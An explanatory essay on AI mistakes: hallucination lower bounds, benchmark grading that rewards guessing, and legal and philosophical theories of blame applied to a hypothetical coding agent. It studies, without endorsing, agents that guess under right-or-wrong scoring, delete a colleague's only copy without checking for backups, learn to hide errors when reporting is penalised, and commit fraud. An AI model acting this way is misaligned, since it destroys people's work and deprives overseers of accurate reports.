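Some problems are hard in the typical case as well, and common encryption schemes rely on this. In these schemes, a public key mathematically determines the private key that decrypts the messages. Anyone with the public key therefore has all the information needed to find the private key, but if the keys are long enough, no publicly known method can find it on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time. An agent forced to guess the private key would almost certainly be wrong, but nobody needs it to guess, so it can easily avoid the mistake by saying it doesn't know.

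An error rate therefore means little unless we state which tasks the agent faces and how much computation it may use. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this a formal requirement for any claim of general competence, and warns that a small change in the mix of tasks can invalidate such a claim. Suppose an agent fails on only 0.1% of its tasks. Replacing 1% of its tasks with the kind it fails on would raise its failure rate to about 1.1%, eleven times as high. Today's average is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate if those tasks become more common. Worst-case performance doesn't measure how common they are now.

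The objection does not apply to errors caused by deadlines. The mail sorter misreads ordinary letters, not ones designed to defeat it, because it has too little time before the next letter arrives. The error rate depends on the machine and how quickly letters arrive, so it has to be measured. A faster machine would misread fewer letters, unless its owner used the extra speed to sort more mail.

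## Lower bounds on false statements by language models

Language models are a useful test of these ideas because researchers have proved lower bounds on how often the models make false statements and have also measured the actual rates. A plausible but false statement by a language model is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

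A wrong date is always an error in hindsight, but given the information the model had, it is an error only if the model had a better option, such as saying that it didn't know. Much of the disagreement about whether hallucination is inevitable is about whether a theorem allows the model that option.

### Facts that appear only once

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge collection of text, so that it produces each passage about as often as people would write it. The result is a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers.

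In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower bound on how often base models make false statements about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which every statement in the training text is true and the world doesn't change.

The bound uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose each document states one fact, and a particular fact is stated with probability p. The chance that it appears in exactly one of n documents is np(1 − p)^(n−1). The chance that it appears in none of them but does appear in the next one is p(1 − p)^n. For a rare fact, the second number is almost exactly the first divided by n. Summing over all facts shows that the probability that the next document states a new fact is about the number of facts seen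 once, divided by n.

If 20 of every 100 birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of a person's birthday, about 20% of future birthday statements will give birthdays that the text never mentioned. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in natural text. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore also give birthdays that are not in the training text. The training text doesn't show which of these are true, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the 20% will be false.

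In its simplest form, the bound on the hallucination rate is

once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The bound holds for any learning algorithm with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, provided that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from the definition of calibration above. The third term is tiny for statements about lunches, because a person could have eaten countless other things in other places. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which leaves no bound.

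The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues fixes this. For questions with arbitrary answers, it replaces the last two terms with 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a once-seen share of 20% and a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the minimum is only about 8%. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model does no worse than about 20%, so the 19% bound is nearly as high as it could be.

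The argument does not cover many familiar hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to articles and books, one of the most notorious early hallucinations, because most real publications appear in several places, such as library indexes and their authors' web pages. They also see none for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or for false summaries of a document that the model was given and could check. These errors need another explanation, such as the model being too small to store everything in its training data.

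### Generating statements and checking them

Kalai and colleagues derived the newer bound from a more general result, which compares producing valid statements with recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from natural text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if its probability of producing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If the model misclassifies a share m of the statements, then the share of errors in the text it generates is at least

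2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements that the model accepts appear in natural text and how often they appear in the model's own output.

The model can fail the test in two ways. If it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, it produces each of them with probability above 1/|E|, so at least a tenth of its output is wrong. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of natural text, a calibrated model must also produce rejected statements about a tenth of the time. Valid statements can make up very little of that tenth, because there are only |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. Each kind of failure affects only half the test, which explains the factor of 2.

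A model with no information about someone's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misclassifies the valid examples, which are half of the test. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it optimises the model's fit to the text. If the model produced accepted statements too rarely, raising all their probabilities slightly would improve that fit.

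This result also covers errors caused by a model's design rather than by missing facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. If it must continue with "her mind" or "his mind", and the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that used more of the preceding words could easily tell the openings apart.

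Kalai and colleagues give a more recent example, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and correctly counts one D. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems too hard to compute.

### A model that can say "I don't know"

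These theorems don't show that a finished assistant must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the program never makes a false statement. The bound still holds, because the program's output is so unlike natural text that δ is large.

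This program is not calibrated in the sense of matching natural text, but it could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense that applies to forecasters. An assistant can assign each date a 1-in-365 chance of being someone's birthday and decline to name one, while a base model that assigns the same probabilities names a date because people who write about birthdays usually do.

Post-training can make a model more likely to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as post-training trading calibration for fewer hallucinations. This fits their theorem, although they note that a multiple-choice test measures a different kind of calibration from theirs.

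### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute assistants' frequent guessing, even when they can abstain, to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

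Their remedy is to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that would put the threshold at two thirds.) If a model is 80% sure of its answer, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If it is 60% sure, its expected score is −0.6.

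Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. The table shows the model's expected results if it answers everything and if it answers only the 60.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
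| Answer above 75% confidence | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

Right-or-wrong grading ranks the model higher when it makes ten times as many false statements.

Mathematically, this is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − t for abstaining. Earlier hallucination tests also penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty and the main benchmarks to adopt it, because a separate hallucination test will have little influence if every prominent ranking still rewards guessing. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that guesses readily does better under a mild penalty and a cautious one does better under a severe penalty, so the ranking depends on a number that the models weren't given. Stating the penalty makes one policy best for every t, and evaluators can check whether a model follows it by asking the same questions with different thresholds.

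The rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and it suits a question about a date better than a request for a biography, which may contain thirty correct claims and one false one. The argument against current grading proves that a model trained to maximise its score should guess, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from this incentive. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores at least as well as abstaining when the search finds nothing.

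### Infinitely many errors and negligible probability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a more general claim. It uses a diagonal argument to show that for every computable language model, there is some computable definition of the right answers under which the model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The result doesn't depend on the model's design or training data.

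Suzuki, He, Tian and colleagues (2025) accept that theorem but prove that, with enough training data of good enough quality, the probability of a hallucination can be made negligible. Both results can be true because a model can give wrong answers to infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate, if those questions are rarely asked. The probabilities of all possible questions add up to 1, so some finite list contains all but a billionth of what people will ask. A model that answers everything on that list correctly will almost never be wrong, however it answers the other questions.

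However, the list may be far too long for anyone to compile. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of distinct items appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. If the number of once-seen facts grew as the 0.9th power of the amount of text, a thousandfold increase in text would only halve their share of the text. New facts also keep arising after training ends. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a negligible rate is possible. Their result is a better guide than the infinite set to what developers could achieve in principle, but it doesn't show that developers can collect enough data in practice.

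Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses ideas from economics to model a response as an auction in which parts of the network, each with some of the relevant knowledge, compete to influence the answer. He concludes that no such mechanism can always be truthful while also adding no information beyond what it has, revealing all the relevant knowledge, and producing the best answer that this knowledge allows. Even if the auction is a good model of a neural network, a system needs to give up only one of these four properties. For example, an assistant that withholds something it half knows does not reveal all the relevant knowledge, but it can remain truthful.

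Kalai and colleagues summarise theorems by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either hallucinate some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

A learner that avoids all false statements may have to leave out many valid ones. Suppose the valid statements are integers, and either all integers are valid or only those above some unknown limit. A learner has seen many examples, the smallest of which is −7. If it produces −8, it may be wrong. If it never goes below −7 and there is no limit, it leaves out infinitely many valid numbers. It can always produce a new valid number by adding one to the largest seen so far, but if it did only this, it would never produce most of the valid numbers.

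A learner can therefore make new statements with perfect accuracy, but it may not be able to cover every valid statement without also making false ones. The dilemma also depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. If someone could tell it whether −8 is valid, it could check before stating it, as a mathematician can check a new theorem with a proof checker.

### Measured rates in late 2026

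A test can show how models handle this choice only if it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that does this. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models answer each question once, in their own words and without tools such as web search.

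Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The others in this group are partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

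A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are false.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. These figures imply that it gave a wrong answer to about 12% of the questions and a partial answer or none to about 9%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

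Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high one, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Each therefore gave wrong answers to less than 4% of all questions. Carbon's rate may depend on the setting, since Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's release, gives 11% without naming one. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate shows that a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, which it can do even if it can answer very few questions.

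Which model is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. At t = 0.75, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and Carbon at its medium setting would overtake it if Carbon's accuracy were above about 49%. Carbon's accuracy must be below about 68%, because otherwise Carbon would already have the higher net score at t = 0.5.

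Results for two earlier Claude models show how greater knowledge and more guessing can cancel out. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on an older set of questions, so these results aren't comparable with those above. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with t = 0.5 | Score with t = 0.75 |
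|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 43.4 | −0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 43.4 | −4.2 |

The newer model could answer more questions correctly, but it also attempted more of the ones it couldn't. With the larger penalty, it would have scored lower than the older model, although either model might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated that penalty.

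Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When it came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored slightly above zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was reported soon afterwards to have a hallucination rate of 91%.

According to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, the same model was among the most accurate and capable at the time, so its guessing wasn't due to a general lack of ability. The later gains don't come from easier questions, because the current version leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer, which lowered most scores. The gains also don't seem to come from models memorising the published questions, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

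Artificial Analysis has also made a change of the kind Kalai and colleagues proposed. In its overall ranking of models, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for another 5%, so a model can now gain by abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning that also counts for 10% of the ranking, still gives credit only for correct answers.

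## When a mistake is blameworthy in ethics, law and safety practice

A benchmark that subtracts a point for every wrong answer penalizes a wrong guess as much as a well-founded answer that happens to be wrong. When people judge each other's mistakes, they usually also consider what the person knew before acting and what she could easily have found out. Philosophers, courts and hospitals have each developed ways of doing this, and some of their disagreements matter for artificial agents.

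### A drug that is certainly not the best one

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson concluded that Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better (quoted in Mason 2013, *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*).

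Suppose a cure has a loss of 0, partial relief a loss of 1 and death a loss of 1,000, and that A is sure to bring partial relief. Then A has an expected loss of 1, while B and C each have an expected loss of 500. In hindsight, A is certain to be an error, while B and C each have an even chance of being the best choice. A doctor who tried to minimize errors in hindsight would therefore choose B or C and kill about half her patients.

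Some philosophers still hold that the right act is the one with the best actual result. Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, concludes that the doctor ought to give whichever drug would actually be best. *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, offers a milder defence. It argues that a conscientious person normally avoids what she knows to be wrong because she can find something permissible to do instead. Jill can't, so she may knowingly commit a small wrong rather than risk a terrible one. *A consequentialist distinction* (2008) proposes as a compromise that we ought to do what is actually best but ought to try to do what is best in expectation.

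Mason points out that people use the word "right" for several purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may well say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient, assessing her as a doctor, can say that she was right to prescribe A. Someone reviewing an AI system's error may need both judgments, the first to improve the next decision and the second to assess the agent.

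If we judge Jill by her evidence, we have to decide which evidence counts. In Zimmerman's version of the case, drug A would actually be best, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her favours C. He originally held that she ought to give C. But a review of *Living with Uncertainty*, the book where he argued this, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he never explains what makes evidence "available".

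Holly Smith then found a case that changed Zimmerman's view. A doctor has three options, which might cost the patient a foot, his left hand or his right hand. The doctor has the information to work out the probabilities but not the time, and a reliable colleague tells him that the first option is not the best bet on that information. A conscientious doctor would still choose it, since a foot is the least bad thing to lose. Zimmerman now bases an agent's duty only on what she has justifiably concluded, not on everything her evidence supports. The review objects that a person who borrows a book and forgets about it may then have no duty to return it. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that never thought about backups might have no duty to look for one.

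### The driver who didn't check his brakes

*Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979) describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for the neglect. Yet he was equally negligent in both cases and had no control over whether a child ran into the road.

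This conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle: we can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on things under our control. Nagel observes that we seem to judge negligence by the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Bernard Williams gave the related example of a partly fictional Gauguin, who leaves his family to devote himself to painting. Williams thought our judgment of the choice would depend on whether the painting succeeded, which Gauguin couldn't have known when he left.

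One response, which Adam Smith recommended, is to judge only intentions. Zimmerman argues that the unlucky driver is responsible for more than the lucky one but no more to blame. Nagel doubts that the problem has a solution, because luck also affects a person's character and the situations that test it. The law is divided too. In the United States, murder generally carries a heavier penalty than attempted murder, but the *Model Penal Code*, an influential model statute, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes in at least some cases.

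Because outcomes depend partly on luck, investigators can't reliably identify careless agents from losses alone. If one unchecked deletion in a thousand destroys an only copy, then for each loss there are about 999 equally careless deletions that harmed nobody. An investigator who reads only reports of losses will miss nearly all of this carelessness. The reports will also include agents that checked properly but unluckily relied on a corrupt backup.

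### When ignorance is no excuse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the following example to explain when ignorance excuses. John, who is new to his job at a fitness centre, presses a button that he takes to be a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. Most philosophers think that John's ignorance excuses him unless it was his own fault. Holly Smith called an earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant in this way a "benighting act". John's could have been throwing away the operating booklet unread, or ignoring a warning sign above the button.

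Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that if John didn't realise he ought to read the booklet, he is blameworthy for throwing it away only if that ignorance was itself culpable. For that, the ignorance must ultimately trace back to an akratic act, which is something he did while believing, at that moment, that it was wrong all things considered. Zimmerman thinks that few ignorant acts have an akratic origin. Rosen adds that we can't tell when one does. Harman (2011) reports in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that Rosen therefore concludes that we never know that anyone is blameworthy for an action.

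This doesn't make the acts permissible. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of a kleptomaniac who takes a candy bar. She clearly acts wrongly, but whether she is to blame is a separate question.

Most philosophers reject the conclusion, though they disagree about where the argument fails. Some reply that the belief need not be certain or at the front of the person's mind. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who suspects an action may be wrong and does it anyway can be blameworthy for taking the risk. FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, argues that a person can be blameworthy without any knowing fault. His example is a ruthless businessman, Mr. Potter, who thinks his practices are acceptable because he is too arrogant and incurious to consider otherwise. Neil Levy objects that Potter, as he sees things, has no reason to change,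 so nobody can reasonably expect him to.

Others think that blame depends on how much a person cares about those he affects. On this view, a slaveholder who beats a slave is blameworthy whatever he believes about the morality of slavery, because he shows contempt for the slave's interests. This account works less well for forgetting. In a case by George Sher, a mother leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, forgets it during a long dispute there, and returns to find it unconscious. She loves the dog, and she did nothing wrong by leaving it for what should have been a few minutes. Sher and several others still hold her responsible, because she could and should have remembered.

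Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame her only because they mistake forgetfulness for lack of concern. Experiments by Murray and colleagues suggest otherwise, because people's judgments depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember. That finding doesn't settle whether people are right to assign blame this way.

### Four mental states

Criminal courts have to judge blame even though philosophers disagree about it. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, replaced a confusing set of older terms, such as "maliciously", with four mental states. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the provisions on these mental states are the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law. The table applies the four states to the coding agent that deleted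 "old_runs", as if the agent were a person.

| Mental state | What the Code requires | The deletion of "old_runs" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the actor's "conscious object" | The agent deletes the folder in order to destroy the colleague's work |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the harm is practically certain | It wants only the space, but knows that this is the only copy |
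| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | It notes that there may be no backup and deletes the folder anyway |
| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk but isn't | It never considers whether there is a backup |

A failure to notice a risk is negligent only if it is a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the actor's situation. Recklessness has a similar test, based on what a law-abiding person would do. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, not just negligence.

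A mistake is a defence only if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. Someone who sincerely believes that a folder has a backup doesn't knowingly destroy the only copy, but may still be negligent if a reasonable person would have checked. The Model Penal Code also covers people who avoid finding out. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact is true as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the fact is false. An agent that didn't look for a backup because it thought the folder was very probably the only copy would therefore count as knowing that it was.

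Harm done with purpose or knowledge isn't a mistake in the sense defined at the start, whereas negligent harm is. Recklessness is harder to classify. A reckless agent doesn't know that harm will follow, so the deletion is a mistake. But a general readiness to take unjustified risks with other people's work is a disposition the developers presumably didn't intend, which makes it a form of misalignment. This matters in practice because AI developers already describe some of their models' behaviour as reckless.

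### How much care an agent owes

The reasonable person is a vague standard. A judge, Learned Hand, made it more precise in a case about a barge, the Anna C, which was lying at a busy Manhattan pier in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew retied her lines while nobody was aboard her. She broke loose, hit another vessel and sank, and the court had to decide whether her owner should have kept an attendant on board. In Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the answer depends on three quantities, which Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* summarises as

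B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. When the inequality holds, the owner must take the precaution. P should include only the risk that the precaution would remove, since an attendant who could prevent half of all such accidents is worth half as much as one who could prevent them all.

In the earlier disk-space example, P × L was 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and B was only 0.1, so the agent should have checked. Suppose it checks and finds a copy with the right date and size. The remaining chance that the copy is corrupt might be one in 100,000, which makes P × L 0.01. If B is 0.5 for restoring the copy to test it, the agent may skip that test. If the copy turns out to be corrupt, the colleague still loses everything, but the agent took all the care that the formula requires.

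The same omission can be careless in one agent and reasonable in another. If the first check would take a human administrator ten minutes, at a loss of 3, the formula wouldn't require her to make it. A program that can read a backup log in a second has a lower B, so it should make more checks than a person would, at least of the kinds it does well.

An agent that carelessly underestimates P will conclude from the formula that it owes no care, so P has to be the probability a reasonable agent would have estimated. Pricing every loss also raises a moral objection. In a well-known account based on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision, the manufacturer compares a precaution costing $137.5 million with accident losses of $49.5 million and decides against it. Applying the formula leads to the same decision, even though the losses include people burned to death.

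Strict liability makes a particular party pay for a harm, such as lost work, whether or not that party was at fault. Nagel allows that this may have legal uses but thinks it would be irrational as a moral position. The *Model Penal Code* generally reduces offences without a fault requirement to "violations".

One advantage of strict liability for AI agents is that a court needn't determine what the agent knew. If a company had to pay for every lost folder, it would expect to pay 1 per unchecked deletion, so it would gain by adding a check that costs 0.1. But it would pay the same for a mistake as for sabotage, so strict liability compensates the victim without showing whether the agent's information or its aims need correcting.

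### Just culture

Hospitals and airlines have a further reason to separate kinds of mistake, because they depend on staff to report mistakes. Someone who expects punishment for a slip has a reason to hide it. Suppose nurses on a ward make 100 slips a year, five of them because of confusing drug labels. If nurses report every slip, the labels will appear in five reports. If they report only one slip in ten because they fear punishment, there is a 59% chance that the labels won't appear in any.

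The psychologist James Reason and the safety engineer David Marx developed an approach called "just culture", which protects people who report honest errors but does not protect everyone. Marx (2001) explains in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* that no organisation can have an entirely "blame-free" system, because society rightly expects some conduct to have consequences.

AHRQ PSNet's *Conversation with David Marx, JD* distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Human error is inadvertent, as when a driver notices that she has drifted above the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person has come to think is justified, such as confirming one patient identifier when the rules require two. Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a serious risk. The usual advice to managers is to console people for human error, coach them for at-risk behaviour and discipline them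 for reckless behaviour.

In at-risk behaviour, unlike the Code's negligence, the person chooses the shortcut, often because experience seems to support it. If skipping an identity check causes harm once in a thousand times, a nurse who skips it 500 times has a 61% chance of never harming anyone. She may reasonably feel that her experience supports skipping it. An AI agent trained only on outcomes could acquire the same habit in the same way.

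Critics doubt that organisations apply these categories well. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* reports that many healthcare leaders can define all three correctly and are sure they have a just culture, but still have personnel policies that lead to unjust discipline. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on accidents, has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and blameworthy behaviour matters more than where they draw it. After a patient dies, a manager may call a shortcut reckless despite having ignored it for years. Who is punished then depends on moral luck, and staff learn to keep quiet about their mistakes.

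### Applying the categories to an artificial agent

One view is that most of this can't apply to AI, because blame needs a moral agent. Nagel notes that blaming someone means judging the person, not just regretting that he exists or that his action happened, and that this judgment "takes only a certain kind of object". The *Model Penal Code* defines its mental states in terms of what an actor is conscious or aware of. Its definition of a "person" includes corporations and other associations where relevant, but it doesn't mention machines.

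On this view, investigators of the deleted folder should ask who let the agent delete files on a disk with no snapshots, and what those people knew about it. Holly Smith's account fits such cases well. A company that skips testing, and so never learns that its agent deletes folders without checking for backups, has committed a benighting act. If its engineers had warned it that the tests were necessary, the company may even have committed a knowing fault of the sort that Rosen and Zimmerman require, with a written record of it.

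The other view keeps the distinctions but drops the question of what anyone deserves. An agent acts "recklessly" in this functional sense if it registers a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason, whether or not it is conscious of anything. The category helps to decide what to fix. If the agent relied on a corrupt backup, only the backups need fixing. If it typed a character that stood for the whole home directory, a tool that refuses such commands may be enough. An agent that never considered backups needs training or instructions to look for them. But more information won't help an agent that noted the risk and deleted the folder anyway. Its developers have to change how much weight it gives to other people's losses.

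Some of the philosophical accounts are easier to apply to software than to people. Nobody can replay the mother's afternoon, so it is hard to establish whether she could have remembered her dog. But developers can often run a copy of an agent through the same situation a hundred times. If the copy checks for a backup in 90 of those runs, the agent was able to check in the run where it didn't. Rosen and Zimmerman's account is much harder to apply, because it would require showing that the agent believed it was doing wrong.

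Defenders of the first view can reply that words like "reckless" imply blame even when the speaker doesn't intend it. A company that calls its model reckless may distract from its own decision to release it. That is a good reason to state who was responsible for the release, but not to give up the distinction between an agent that missed a risk and one that ignored it. A court deciding who should compensate the colleague can follow the first view while the engineers follow the second.

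The just culture categories need some adjustment for AI agents. Just culture separates the worker from the system around her, and managers who follow it tolerate slips partly because they can't redesign people. An AI developer can change both the agent and its surroundings. All copies of the agent also share its habits. A habit that destroys a folder in one of every thousand deletions will destroy about a thousand folders over a million deletions, so what looks like an isolated slip in one session may be a design fault that affects all sessions.

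The danger that punishment leads to concealment may also carry over to AI agents, even if they feel no fear. Suppose a training process lowers an agent's score whenever the agent reports deleting the wrong folder, but can't detect unreported deletions. The agent then scores higher by staying silent, so training will tend to favour silence.

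## How alignment targets should treat mistakes

An alignment target is the description of behaviour and values that developers try to train an AI system to have. What they reward in training influences which mistakes the system learns to avoid and which it learns to hide. The coding agent would have no reason to look for a backup if its target tolerated every mistake, but it could not meet a target that tolerated none.

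### Trying to do what the operator wants

Under one well-known definition of alignment, an aligned system can still make many mistakes. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as she can. She may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not realise that her employer would mind it. Learning more about the world or her employer would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

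Suppose an assistant buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them, but he prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour, because she was trying to buy what her employer wanted and was wrong about what that was. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

By this definition, the agent that relied on a corrupt backup was aligned. The agent that saw the word "old" and deleted the folder without looking is harder to classify. Christiano expects an aligned system to think about whether to ask, weighing how much the decision matters to the operator, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. An aligned system can also get this decision wrong, for example by not realising that it is allowed to interrupt. So the agent that skipped the check was aligned if it misjudged how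 much checking mattered and misaligned if it didn't care, but the result on disk is the same in both cases.

Christiano preferred a narrow definition because he thought the other problems were much less urgent and probably needed different techniques. He also called his definition "extremely imprecise", since it's unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. A system's training objective doesn't determine what it is trying to do. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but most people aren't trying to maximise it. He considered "what the operator wants" even more problematic than "trying".

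The definition also sets no minimum standard of care, so an assistant that means well but keeps losing people's work could still count as aligned. Christiano was describing one problem, not everything a developer should want, so a target has to require more than good intentions.

### Reasons inside and outside the system

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups AI risks by the kind of precaution they call for. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, but the system didn't know that it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause an outage because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. The fourth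 group, structural risks, covers harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault.

They use "knowingly" in a very broad sense, and their fuller definition depends on where the reasons for the harm lie. Harm comes from misalignment if the reasons are intrinsic, meaning that they are in the system or its training and the developer would not endorse them, and from a mistake if the reasons are extrinsic, meaning that they are in the system's circumstances.

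Suppose a system tells a joke to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral. The joke would have been fine almost anywhere else, so the reason for the harm is extrinsic. Now suppose training has led an AI trader to honestly believe that its fraud is legitimate. Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment rather than a mistake because the false belief came from the trader's training. They also count learned "instinctive" biases and harm that the model doesn't try to hide as misalignment.

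Under Christiano's definition, whether the trader is aligned depends on what it thinks its developers want. If it thinks they would approve of its trades, it is trying to do what they want, so it is aligned but mistaken. If it thinks they would object but would be wrong to, it is misaligned by both definitions. The DeepMind classification is more useful for fixing the trader, because better market data won't help and every other copy will commit the same fraud.

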